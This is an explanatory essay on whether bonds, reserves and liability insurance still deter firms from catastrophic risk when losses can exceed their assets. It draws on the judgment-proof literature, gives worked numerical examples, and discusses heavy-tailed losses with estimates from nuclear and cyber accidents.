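# Whether bonds, reserves and insurance deter catastrophic risk when losses can exceed them

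## What are bonds, reserves and liability insurance, and what are they for?

Financial security is money, or a promise of money, that a firm arranges in advance to pay for harm it may cause. It may be a bond, a reserve or a liability insurance policy, and the most it will pay is its security limit. Governments require it of businesses whose failures can hurt outsiders. In the United States, these include operators of landfills, oil tankers, offshore drilling rigs, underground fuel tanks, mines and nuclear power stations, according to *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001), a Resources for the Future survey of the American rules.

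Some accidents cost far more than that limit. Suppose a firm has lodged a bond of $1 billion in cash with its regulator, owns another $4 billion of assets, and then causes $100 billion of harm. The bond pays the first $1 billion. Victims and the government can sue for the rest, but they can collect only $4 billion more before the firm has nothing left. The shareholders owe nothing further, because the law limits their loss to what they put into the company. The remaining $95 billion falls on the victims, or on the state if it helps them. A $100 billion accident therefore costs the firm the same as a $5 billion one. Economists have asked since the 1980s how much reason such a firm still has to prevent the larger accident.

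Even the $4 billion is an upper limit. When an American firm files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay halts most claims against it, and environmental claims generally rank no higher than those of other creditors, so victims compete with lenders and suppliers for whatever is left. Firms can also reduce their assets beforehand by paying out earnings or moving property overseas. Boyd cites a study by Ringleb and Wiggins that attributes a 20% increase in the number of small US corporations between 1967 and 1980 to the wish to avoid liability.

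This shortfall is familiar in mining and drilling. Glacial Minerals, a mining company that went bankrupt in the early 1990s, left 28 sites in western Pennsylvania discharging mine water, and its bonds paid for treatment at only three of them. Mackie and Besco (2020), in *Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance for End of Life Obligations*, write that a regulator must then either do the work with public money or leave it undone and let the people nearby live with the damage. They cite an estimate that four of the largest US coal producers used bankruptcy to shed about $1.9 billion of such obligations after 2012. More recently, the Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land for drilling, proposed lowering the minimum bonds for oil and gas operators. The advocacy group Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) estimates that the change could leave taxpayers exposed to $6.2 billion of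 cleanup costs. A regulator could have estimated the cost of these routine cleanups in advance and covered it in full. A catastrophe is harder to cover because it may cost more than the firm could have put up.

### Who holds the money and who loses it

The instruments differ in where the money sits before an accident and in whose money is gone afterwards.

| Instrument | Who holds the money beforehand | Who loses it, and when |
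|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The regulator, or a bank that holds it for the regulator | The firm, as soon as the regulator draws on the account |
| Surety bond | A guarantor, usually an insurance company | The guarantor, if the firm defaults; the guarantor then claims the money back from the firm |
| Reserve or minimum asset requirement | The firm | The firm, when it has to pay for the harm |
| Liability insurance | An insurer, which charges a premium | The insurer, when the firm is liable, whether or not the firm is solvent |
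| Captive | An insurance company that the firm itself owns | The firm, through its subsidiary |
| Mutual | An insurance company that its policyholders own | All the policyholders, through the company's capital and later premiums |
| Industry pool | A common fund, or the member firms under an agreement to contribute | All the members, whichever of them caused the harm |
| Reinsurance | A second insurer, which insures the first | The second insurer, for the share of the first insurer's losses that it agreed to bear |

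Boyd calls cash deposits "particularly iron-clad". The regulator is the sole beneficiary, an independent bank manages the account, and the firm gets back whatever remains once it has met its obligations. But the firm can't use the money in the meantime. A trust fund eases this by letting the firm pay in over several years, though a claim may arrive before the fund is full.

A firm with a surety bond keeps its cash and pays the surety a fee. Because the surety pays only if the firm cannot or will not, the fee depends mainly on the chance that the firm goes bankrupt, and sureties tend to set it as a percentage of the bond's face value. A bank's letter of credit works in much the same way. An insurer pays claims whether or not the client is solvent, so it has more reason to assess how dangerous the client is and charge accordingly.

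Bonds and insurance also differ in how they are used. The owner of a landfill knows that it will one day have to cap the site and plant it over, and regulators usually secure that duty with a bond. Nobody knows whether the landfill will poison the groundwater, and the usual security for that risk is insurance. Boyd warns against distinguishing the two too sharply, and insurance companies sell many of the surety bonds. Still, a catastrophic accident is clearly more like poisoned groundwater than like the planned closure of a site. A proposal to "bond" a catastrophic risk therefore applies an instrument that developed around predictable costs to a very unpredictable one.

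A reserve consists of assets that the firm itself holds. The Harvard economist Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analyses the simplest rule, which bars anyone with less than a set amount of assets from engaging in a dangerous activity. Capital requirements for banks are similar. The weakness of this rule is that the firm need not keep the assets separate from the rest of its business. Some American regulators let coal companies "self-bond", which means showing that they are financially strong instead of setting money aside. If a company later fails, it no longer has the financial strength that the regulator relied on. Mackie and Besco conclude that firms should fund such reserves in full before operations begin and put them beyond the reach of other creditors, which makes a reserve very similar to a deposit.

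The wording of an insurance policy matters as much as the maximum it pays. An "occurrence" policy covers harm whose cause fell within the policy period, even if the claim comes years later. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims that victims bring and the firm reports during that period, so it can lapse before anyone discovers a harm that develops slowly. Either type can also exclude whole classes of accident.

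Boyd observes that because a captive insurer is not independent of the firm it insures, a regulator has to watch the captive's finances much as it would watch the firm's own. A captive resembles other insurance, and its premiums may well reflect risk, but if it buys no reinsurance, it brings in no outside money.

Mutuals and pools bring in money from other firms in the same trade. Alberta's Orphan Fund, for example, collects a levy from oil and gas operators and closes the wells that bankrupt operators leave behind, but it has come to rely increasingly on loans from the provincial government. Reinsurance brings in money from insurers elsewhere and, through catastrophe bonds, from investors who lose their principal if a defined disaster occurs. It does not by itself raise the amount a victim can claim under the original policy, though it may allow the first insurer to offer a higher limit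 than it could carry alone.

In the opening example, using a different instrument would change who loses the first $1 billion. If a surety had provided the money, it could then make its own claim on the firm's $4 billion. If an insurer had provided it, the firm would have lost only the premium and any deductible on that $1 billion. Neither change would affect the top $95 billion of the loss.

### Compensation and deterrence

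Governments have two reasons to want this money available. It compensates victims, or spares taxpayers from doing so, and the prospect of losing it may deter the firm from taking the risk at all. An instrument can achieve one of these aims without the other, though officials and economists often mention them together.

Section 108(b) of the US Superfund law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require financial security from classes of industrial facility. EPA's *Financial Responsibility Requirements Under CERCLA § 108(b)* (2017), a proposed rule for hardrock mines, would have adjusted the required amount for safer practices, and the agency expected this to give mines an incentive to adopt them. A year later, EPA decided not to impose any requirement. It now interpreted "risk" in the statute as only the financial risk that taxpayers would have to pay for a cleanup, excluding risks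 to health and the environment. The federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld that interpretation, according to the National Law Review. Under this interpretation, the purpose of the security is to protect public funds, and any effect on accidents is incidental.

State funds for leaking petrol tanks provided compensation without deterrence. After federal law required tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks, most states set up funds to pay on the owners' behalf and financed them with taxes on petrol. The tax was the same for careful and careless stations, and drivers ended up paying most of it, so a station gained nothing from better tanks. Boyd adds that the funds were cheaper and easier to join than private insurance, and drew customers away from insurers who would have based their premiums on risk.

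A payment can also deter harm without compensating the victim. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, that if injurers paid the state for the harm they caused and victims bore their own losses, both would have the right incentives to be careful. Fines work this way, as do forfeited deposits that go to the treasury.

Shavell suspects that governments impose these requirements mainly to see victims paid, but he thinks the incentive to prevent harm is a better justification, because lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver money. A survey he cites found that victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out. This objection has less force against a letter of credit, because a regulator can draw on it almost at once, leaving the polluter to prove that it was not liable. Shavell still seems right about catastrophes, though, because a bond may cover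 very little of the harm. A $1 billion bond would compensate for only 1% of $100 billion in harm, so if the bond is worth having, that is mostly because of the accidents it prevents.

### Where the incentive comes from

Money in an account deters a firm only if the firm could lose it, usually through liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. Of the two main forms of liability, strict liability makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it took less care than the courts require. "Care" here means whatever a firm spends or gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. Negligence is the more common rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

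In *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, Shavell gives the example of a precaution that costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 7%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $3,000 of harm on average. A strictly liable firm takes it to save $3,000 in expected damages. Under negligence, if courts treat the precaution as part of due care, the firm takes it to avoid liability altogether. In principle both rules lead to the same care, but strict liability requires a court only to measure the harm, while negligence also requires it to know what the firm did and should have done. Courts applying negligence will therefore miss precautions they cannot see.

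Strict liability and negligence also differ in how they affect the activity level, meaning how much of the dangerous activity a firm engages in, if any. An oil shipper affects the risk of a spill through both how well it runs its tankers and how much oil it ships. Even well-run tankers sometimes leak. Strict liability makes the company pay for those leaks, which gives it a reason to ship less, but under negligence a careful company pays nothing for them and so ships too much. This is a serious gap in the negligence rule when the activity remains dangerous after every sensible precaution.

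All of this assumes the firm can pay. A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it is liable for. Even a company with $5 billion is judgment-proof against a $100 billion claim. In Shavell's example, someone with only $20,000 to lose gains just $600 (3% of $20,000) from the $1,000 precaution and will probably skip it, although it is worth $3,000 to society as a whole.

Insurance brings a different problem, moral hazard, which is the loss of incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. Liability insurance once seemed indecent for this reason. The legal scholar Tunc, whom Shavell quotes, wrote that at the start of the nineteenth century such insurance "would have been unthinkable", and the Soviet Union banned it outright. By 1990, insurers were making more than 90% of liability payments in the United States.

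The old worry that insurance weakens the incentive to take precautions was partly right. If the firm buys full cover for the $100,000 accident and the insurer cannot see what precautions it takes, the firm has no reason to spend $1,000 on the precaution. If the insurer can see, it will lower the premium by $3,000 for a firm that takes the precaution, so the firm keeps its full incentive. An insurer that cannot see can use a cruder remedy and leave part of the loss with the firm. With cover of only $60,000, the firm bears the other $40,000, so the precaution saves it $1,200 on average and is still worth the $1,000.

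Being judgment-proof also reduces the incentive to buy insurance. For the person with $20,000, a fair premium for full cover against a 10% chance of a $100,000 liability would be $10,000. Four-fifths of that would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims, so the person may sensibly buy little cover or none. This is a large part of the economic case for making security compulsory, and it applies most strongly to the firms that could cause harm furthest in excess of their assets.

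## How much incentive remains when the harm exceeds what the firm can lose?

The standard model comes from Summers's *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) and Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm spends x a year on care. The annual chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h, and the most the firm can lose is y. The firm is strictly liable and, in the simplest version, cares only about its expected costs.

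Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the x that minimises

x + p(x)h.

The firm also pays for the care, but after an accident it loses only h or y, whichever is smaller. It therefore minimises

x + p(x)·min(y, h).

One more dollar of care lowers the chance of an accident by −p′(x). More care is worthwhile for society until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm, which happens at −p′(x)h = 1. A firm that can lose only y, which is less than h, stops earlier, at −p′(x)y = 1. If y is a tenth of h, the last dollar the firm spends prevents $10 of expected harm, and the firm turns down further precautions that would prevent $9 or $8 per dollar.

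The firm spends nothing on care if even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar, that is, if −p′(0)y is below 1.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an accident would do $100 billion of harm and that its yearly chance is p(x) = 0.02·exp(−0.01x), where x is spending on care in millions of dollars. With no spending on care the chance is 2%, and every $69 million spent halves it.

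The best level of care satisfies −p′(x)h = 1. With a harm of $100 billion (h = 100,000, in millions), the condition becomes 20·exp(−0.01x) = 1, because 0.02 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 20. The best spending is therefore x = 100·ln 20, or about $300 million, which leaves a 0.1% chance of harm. For a firm with $10 billion at stake, the condition is 2·exp(−0.01x) = 1, so it spends about $69 million and leaves a 1% chance.

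| What the firm can lose | Yearly spending on care | Yearly chance of the accident | Care plus the firm's expected loss | Care plus society's expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | none | 2% | $20 million | $2,000 million |
| $5 billion | none | 2% | $100 million | $2,000 million |
| $10 billion | $69 million | 1% | $169 million | $1,069 million |
| $20 billion | $139 million | 0.5% | $239 million | $639 million |
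| $50 billion | $230 million | 0.2% | $330 million | $430 million |
| $100 billion | $300 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $400 million |

With only a tenth of the harm at stake, the firm still achieves about half of the worthwhile reduction in risk, because it takes the cheapest precautions first. Doubling its stake to $20 billion halves the remaining risk. With $5 billion or less at stake, liability gives it no reason to take precautions. The firm described at the start, with a $1 billion bond and $4 billion of other assets, has exactly $5 billion to lose and would spend nothing.

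These figures depend heavily on the assumed curve. If the only available precaution were a single $300 million safety system that cut the chance from 2% to 0.1%, a firm would buy it only if it had about $15.8 billion or more to lose, so the $10 billion firm would do nothing. But even a firm with very little to lose will take a precaution that is effective and nearly free. Shavell proves more generally, including for firms that dislike risk, that a firm takes no care when its assets are low enough, and that above that level its care rises with its assets. The example also assumes a single size of accident, but actual losses vary, and a firm bears the smaller ones in full.

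The shortfall also affects whether the firm takes up the activity at all. Suppose a project would earn the firm $250 million a year before the costs of care and accidents. With $10 billion at stake, the firm counts those costs as $169 million and goes ahead. But the project would cost society $400 million a year even with the best care, and $1,069 million with the care this firm would take. In Shavell's own example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear power station that could cause billions in losses, because it ignores losses above $100 million.

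This second distortion has no threshold. A firm that has already stopped taking care still becomes more willing to do dangerous things as it has less to lose. A firm with $5 billion at stake needs to earn at least $100 million a year to make the activity worthwhile, while a firm with $1 billion needs only $20 million. Safety regulation doesn't fully solve this. If a regulator ordered the $10 billion firm to spend the full $300 million on care, the firm would count its yearly costs as $310 million, still $90 million too low.

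A negligence rule can induce more care than strict liability. If courts define due care as spending $300 million, a firm that spends that much owes nothing after an accident, whereas under strict liability the same spending only makes a payment less likely. In the example, a firm with about $37 billion at stake would spend $200 million under strict liability but the full $300 million under negligence. The $10 billion firm would still rather spend $69 million and risk its assets. Negligence also does not reduce excessive activity, as the case of the oil shipper showed.

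Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that even the advantage for care depends on how courts treat causation. In practice, a careless firm can often avoid liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. This reduces what a careless firm can expect to pay, and in the simple model above it removes the advantage entirely.

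A firm may also avoid paying because victims never sue or cannot prove who harmed them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan reserve the term "disappearing defendant" for this case. In the simple model, a one-in-ten chance of paying $100 billion has the same effect on care as a certain loss of $10 billion. Limited assets and the chance of escaping liability compound each other. If a firm with $10 billion at stake thinks a court would hold it liable only half the time, it expects an accident to cost it $5 billion on average, and it spends nothing on care.

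### What the firm can lose

A firm's cash and equipment are only part of what it can lose. After a large accident, shareholders can either put in more money to keep the company alive or let it go bankrupt and lose their shares. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, argue that they will pay only if the company is worth more to them than the damages. They therefore stand to lose the company's market value, which includes its expected future profits.

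If any accident would bankrupt the company, their model implies that this value equals yearly profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the yearly chance of an accident. With an interest rate of 10% and an accident chance of 1%, a company that earns $1.1 billion a year is worth $10 billion. Even with almost no cash, it might have as much reason to take care as the $10 billion firm in the example. But if its expected profits fell by two-thirds, it would be worth less than $5 billion and would lose that reason altogether. A regulator who looked only at its balance-sheet assets could miss both facts.

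Future profits deter a firm only if an accident would take them away. In a competitive industry, van ’t Veld and colleagues note, shareholders can save their dividends and use them to start an identical company after the old one goes bankrupt, so they lose only the setup cost. A company with market power takes more care because its owners could not easily replace its profits. But van ’t Veld and colleagues prove that such a company always either takes too little care or charges too high a price, so monopoly doesn't solve the problem. They assume that companies have no debt. Shareholders of a company that has borrowed heavily have less to lose, since part of its value belongs to the lenders.

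If one accident could bankrupt a company, its shareholders have a reason to pay out earnings beforehand, because they would lose any spare cash left in it. They can also put the dangerous part of the business into a separate company. When it became clear that the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 would effectively remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, some shippers prepared to divide their fleets into companies that owned one ship each. A Texas oil trader offered to take on ownership of refiners' oil, and liability for it, while it was at sea, charging at least 10 cents a barrel.

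It is harder to say how common this became. According to figures that van ’t Veld and colleagues cite, single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the Act, so the Act cannot explain the whole increase and may explain little of it. However, *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) reports that oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 increased their liability. It explains that a contractor with little to lose takes less care, and the resulting liability can cost the oil company more than it saves by passing on the risk. Splitting up the business is therefore most attractive to a company that can leave all the liability behind.

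Competition may reduce y even if no existing company reorganises. Firms with little to lose can ignore part of the harm they might cause, which lets them charge lower prices. Van ’t Veld and colleagues find that only the smallest firms survive once liability applies, if large firms have no advantage in production costs or safety. The result reverses if large firms are sufficiently better at preventing accidents, for example if a firm twice the size of another has no more accidents in total.

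Posting a bond gives a firm more to lose only if the money would otherwise have been out of its victims' reach. Suppose a firm has a business worth $9 billion and $1 billion in cash, and a regulator makes it deposit the cash as a bond. If the firm would have kept the cash within reach of its victims anyway, the amount it can lose, y, is $10 billion with or without the bond. But if the shareholders were about to take the cash as a dividend, y would have fallen to $9 billion, and the bond keeps it at $10 billion. In the worked example, this lowers the chance of an accident from 1.11% to 1%, which prevents about $111 million of expected harm a year.

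If the dividend argument is right, cash bonds often do increase what shareholders can lose, because a firm at risk of bankruptcy has little reason to keep spare cash voluntarily. But the increase may be smaller than the bond's face value. The firm can respond by paying out other assets. If it borrows the money for the deposit, its shareholders have no more of their own wealth at stake than before, although the lender now has a reason to worry about accidents. And if the deposit earns less than the shareholders could earn elsewhere, they value it at less than $1 billion and mind losing it less. A promise from a guarantor or insurer puts that company's money at risk, so its effect on the firm's care depends on what the company charges the firm and requires it to do.

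Even a bond that consists entirely of new money can have very different effects on different firms:

| What the firm can lose before the bond | After a $1 billion bond | Change in the yearly chance of an accident | Expected harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $5 billion | none | none |
| $5 billion | $6 billion | 2% to 1.67% | $333 million |
| $10 billion | $11 billion | 1% to 0.91% | $91 million |
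| $50 billion | $51 billion | 0.2% to 0.196% | $4 million |

In this example the bond has the most effect on a firm that is just at the threshold. It does not lead the $4 billion firm to take more care, but it raises that firm's expected accident losses from $80 million to $100 million a year, which makes the activity less attractive. If that keeps the firm out of the business, the bond still prevents harm.

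### Preventing accidents and limiting the damage

So far we have assumed that care makes an accident less likely without changing how much harm it does. A pilot's care is roughly like this, since a crash is about as deadly whatever caused it. Other precautions, such as lifeboats, don't prevent the accident but reduce the harm it does. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that a limit on what the firm can lose affects these two kinds of precaution very differently.

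A follow-up paper, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, illustrates the difference with numbers. A firm has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of causing harm of 120. If carelessness doubles the chance to 20%, the expected harm rises from 12 to 24 and the firm's own expected loss rises from 10 to 20. The firm bears 10 of the extra 12, so it still has a strong reason to be careful. If carelessness instead doubles the harm to 240, the expected harm again rises from 12 to 24, but the firm's expected loss stays at 10 because an accident would take all its assets in either case.

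Suppose a firm with $10 billion at stake has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a containment system would reduce the harm to $50 billion. The system would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, but the firm would pay nothing for it because it would lose the same $10 billion either way. Liability gives a firm no incentive to reduce the harm from an accident if the reduced harm would still bankrupt it. This is a serious limitation because emergency plans, containment and safe distances from cities all work mainly by limiting the damage.

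The reward returns if the firm can bring the harm below y. Suppose a better containment system costs $50 million a year and reduces the harm to $4 billion. A firm that buys it pays $50 million for the system and $40 million in expected damages. A firm that doesn't buy it faces an expected loss of 1% of y. Buying is therefore cheaper for any firm with more than $9 billion at stake, and the $10 billion firm would buy. In general, with p as the fixed chance of an accident, x\* as the best level of spending and h(x\*) as the harm that remains, the firm spends the best amount if

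y ≥ h(x\*) + x\*/p.

Otherwise it spends nothing. So this kind of care jumps from nothing to the best level once the firm's stake reaches a single point, whereas prevention rises gradually with the stake. Because of the term x\*/p, the required stake also grows as the accident becomes rarer. If the chance were 0.5% instead of 1%, the firm would need at least $14 billion at stake before it bought the better system, although the system's benefit to society would still be well above its cost.

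Many precautions make an accident both less likely and less harmful. A motorist who slows down, for example, is less likely to hit someone and does less harm in a collision. A firm facing a loss above y, the most it can lose, still has some reason to take such precautions, but only because they make the accident less likely.

A firm that can decide separately how much to prevent accidents and how much to limit their damage may also get the mix wrong. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of a shipowner who can buy navigation equipment, which prevents wrecks, and lifeboats, which save people after a wreck. An owner who could not pay for all the deaths may leave out the lifeboats. Each wreck then costs the owner more than it would have with lifeboats, so the owner may buy more navigation equipment than would be best. The ship could look very safe because it would rarely sink. An inspector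 who judged a firm by its accident record would miss the problem, particularly if the accident was so rare that it had never happened.

A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it causes has less reason to limit that harm than a firm that might escape a lawsuit. If the first firm can lose only $10 billion and the second expects to pay a tenth of whatever harm it causes, both spend the same amount on preventing a $100 billion accident. But reducing the harm to $50 billion would save the second firm $5 billion in expected payments and the first firm nothing.

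### When money spent on care would have gone to victims

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) shows that a judgment-proof firm may take too much care as well as too little when it pays for precautions with money that victims would later claim, as firms often do. The standard model instead assumes that y, the most the firm can lose, stays the same however much it spends on precautions. This is reasonable where care takes effort instead of money, or where a statute caps the firm's liability.

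Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simple version of his argument. If the firm starts with y and spends x on care, an accident can take only the remaining y − x. The firm therefore minimises

x + p(x)(y − x).

Each dollar the firm spends on care reduces what it would lose in an accident by a dollar. Since an accident happens with probability p(x), that dollar effectively costs the firm only 1 − p(x). If the probability is 30%, the firm pays 70 cents of each dollar of care, and its victims in effect pay the other 30. This discount counteracts the firm's usual incentive to spend too little, and in some cases it leads the firm to spend more than the best amount.

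For rare events, however, the discount almost disappears. With a 1% chance of an accident, it is one cent in the dollar. In the worked example, it raises the $10 billion firm's spending from $69.3 million to $69.6 million, compared with the $300 million that would be best. The firm would spend too much only if, after paying for the best level of care, it had at least $99.9 billion left, enough to cover 99.9% of the harm. Shavell knew about this effect in 1986 but left it out of his model, calling it "not important" in a footnote, which is correct for catastrophes.

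van ’t Veld and colleagues doubt that the effect would occur even for more frequent accidents, at least in companies without debt. Beard's argument requires the firm to leave spare money where victims could take it. If shareholders would otherwise have paid that money to themselves as dividends, a dollar spent on care costs them a full dollar. This objection is persuasive for cash that the firm is free to distribute, but it is weaker where a regulator or a lender prevents the firm from paying it out.

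The discount also doesn't encourage precautions that only limit the damage. Suppose again that the chance of an accident is 1% and the harm would exceed y with or without the precaution. A dollar spent on containment saves the firm one cent on average, because victims can take one dollar less if an accident happens. The firm gets no other benefit, so it spends nothing on containment, as Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show.

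## What changes when losses are heavy-tailed?

In the examples so far, each accident has had a single cost, usually $100 billion. In reality, most accidents of a given kind cost little and a few are ruinous, so a regulator choosing a security limit needs to know how quickly the chance of a loss falls as its size grows. Losses are heavy-tailed if that chance falls so slowly that rare extremes make up much of the total expected loss.

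The usual model for such losses is the Pareto distribution. Every accident costs at least some minimum m, and the chance that it costs more than L is

(m/L)^α.

The tail exponent α sets how heavy the tail is, and a lower α means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare when α = 2, ten times as rare when α = 1, and only about three times as rare when α = 0.5. The Pareto model is popular because it gives simple formulas for the cost of covering large losses. But Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, warn that real losses follow it strictly only above a threshold, which may be very high.

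### How much of the loss lies above the limit

Suppose the firm can lose only its security, so the security limit C replaces y in the earlier model. An accident that causes harm L then costs the firm the smaller of L and C.

The expected loss is easiest to work out one dollar at a time. An accident destroys the billionth dollar only if it costs at least $1 billion, and the formula above gives the chance of that. Adding up these chances for every dollar gives the expected loss. The first m dollars are certain to go, and if α is above 1 the rest add m/(α − 1), which makes a total of

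αm/(α − 1).

Adding up only the dollars above C gives m^α · C^(1−α)/(α − 1). Dividing this by the total gives the uncovered share, the part of the expected loss that lies above the security limit:

(1/α)(m/C)^(α−1).

The table applies the formula to accidents that cost at least $100 million. These figures are illustrative, as are all others in this section that use m = $100 million.

| Tail exponent α | Expected loss per accident | Chance that a loss exceeds $2 billion | Uncovered share, C = $2 billion | Uncovered share, C = $20 billion | Increase in C needed to halve the uncovered share |
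|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $300 million | 1.1% | 15% | 5% | 4 times |
| 1.2 | $600 million | 2.7% | 46% | 29% | 32 times |
| 1.1 | $1,100 million | 3.7% | 67% | 54% | 1,024 times |

With α = 1.1, a $2 billion bond would cover the full loss in more than 96% of accidents but leave two-thirds of the expected loss uncovered. A regulator who judged the bond by how often it was sufficient would overestimate the protection it provides.

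When the tail is this heavy, a tenfold larger bond covers little of the remaining expected loss. With α = 1.1, raising the bond from $2 billion to $20 billion covers an expected $152 million per accident, out of $741 million above the old limit. The layer of losses from $20 billion to $200 billion contributes another $121 million, and the next tenfold layer contributes $96 million. Each layer contributes 79% as much as the one below because it is ten times as wide, while an accident is only about 12.6 times less likely to reach it. With α = 1.5, each layer contributes just 32% as much as the one below, so the same increase in the bond covers most of the expected loss above the old limit.

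At α = 1, every tenfold layer of losses adds the same amount to the expected loss, and below 1 each layer adds more than the one beneath it (twice as much at α = 0.7). In both cases the sum grows without limit, so the expected loss is infinite.

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that real losses are limited by the amount of money in the world, but defend these models because they often fit the recorded losses better. Setting a maximum loss makes the expected value finite, but the result then depends on the maximum. With α = 0.7 and a $2 billion bond, the uncovered share is 76% if the maximum is $100 billion, 88% if it is $1 trillion and 94% if it is $10 trillion. Someone has to choose the maximum, and the accidents on record may all be far smaller than any of these figures.

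### Rarer accidents and smaller accidents

In the single-harm model, a firm gained nothing from reducing the harm unless the harm fell below what the firm had to lose. When losses vary, the firm does gain from a precaution that shrinks all accidents, because it also shrinks the ones the firm pays for in full. But the firm still has much more reason to make accidents rarer than to make the worst ones smaller.

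With α = 1.1 and C = $2 billion, as before, an average accident costs society $1,100 million and the firm $359 million. A precaution that makes accidents rarer without changing how their sizes vary saves the firm 33% of what it saves society. A different precaution might instead raise α to 1.2 without changing the number of accidents. The expected loss per accident would then drop from $1,100 million to $600 million. The firm's expected cost per accident would drop only from $359 million to $325 million, so the firm would save about $34 million, or 7% of the $500 million benefit to society.

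| Precaution, with α = 1.1 and C = $2 billion | Saving to society per accident | Saving to the firm | Firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents the accident altogether | $1,100 million | $359 million | 33% |
| Halves the cost of every accident | $550 million | $155 million | 28% |
| Raises α from 1.1 to 1.2 | $500 million | $34 million | 7% |
| Stops any accident from exceeding $50 billion | $537 million | nothing | 0% |

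A firm's incentive to reduce the severity of accidents thus depends on which losses a precaution reduces. For a sprinkler system that halves the damage from every fire, the firm keeps most of the incentive it has for prevention. An emergency shutdown that works only after an accident's losses pass $50 billion has no value to the firm, although it would remove almost half of society's expected loss.

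The gap can lead a firm to the wrong choice even when both options cost the same. Cutting the number of accidents by 10% would save society $110 million for every accident that now happens, and the firm would keep $36 million of that. Raising α to 1.2 would save society $500 million but the firm only $34 million, so the firm would choose the 10% cut.

A larger bond narrows the gap between the firm's benefit and the total benefit but doesn't close it. With C = $20 billion, the firm's share of the benefit from preventing accidents rises from 33% to 46%, and its share of the benefit from raising α from 1.1 to 1.2 rises from 7% to 17%.

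### Measured tail exponents

Nuclear power is one of the few dangerous industries in which researchers have tried to estimate the dollar cost of every known accident. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) found that losses from nuclear accidents had a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1, with no sign of a maximum loss. The paper compared this with probabilistic safety analysis, in which engineers list the ways a plant could fail and estimate the probability and damage of each. In the engineers' distribution, losses above $1 billion had almost no probability.

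Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, then built a larger database of 174 accidents and incidents between 1946 and 2014 from journal articles, company filings, press releases and newspapers. For each event they added up property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims in 2013 dollars, plus $6 million for every death. They fitted a Pareto distribution to the 59 events since 1980 that cost more than $20 million. The exponent that made the recorded losses most probable was about 0.55, and it stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 as they raised the threshold towards $1 billion. Fukushima cost $166 billion, nearly 60% of the total for all 174 events.

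Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, also concluded that the losses call for a model with an infinite mean, and that nobody could therefore insure them without a limit. The agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent, because Wheatley and colleagues enlarged the 102-event database that the two earlier teams had used.

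The exponent also depends on which accidents are included. Wheatley and colleagues get 0.4 (standard error 0.19) from the five largest events since 1980. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also gets 0.4, by finding the value at which one accident would typically make up 60% of the total. But when Wheatley and colleagues include the accidents before 1980, a single Pareto curve fits poorly. A two-part curve fits better, and its exponent for losses above $800 million is 0.87 (standard error 0.16). This estimate uses 23 events, and the true value could be slightly above 1.

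A lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the longer record about as well as the two-part curve. But with the lognormal values that Wheatley and colleagues report, about four-fifths of the expected loss from an event costing over $20 million would still lie above $2 billion. For a bond, the share of the loss beyond any limit a firm could afford matters more than whether the mean is strictly infinite, and that share is fairly similar under both curves.

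Estimates of the total differ much more. Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average loss per event of $1.4–1.5 billion if Fukushima was as bad as a nuclear accident can get. If the worst case is ten times as costly as Fukushima, the average is $4.0–5.4 billion, and if it is 100 times as costly, $11–20 billion. They do not think the larger maximums are absurd, because an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could destroy property worth tens of trillions of dollars.

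The early evidence on cyber losses came from stolen personal records. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found an exponent of 0.7 for thefts affecting more than 70,000 people. Chen and Wang cite later work that puts the exponent for cyber losses at 0.6–0.7. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) reviews work by other researchers, who have modelled the size of data breaches with a lognormal distribution or a Pareto distribution cut off at a maximum, both of which have finite means.

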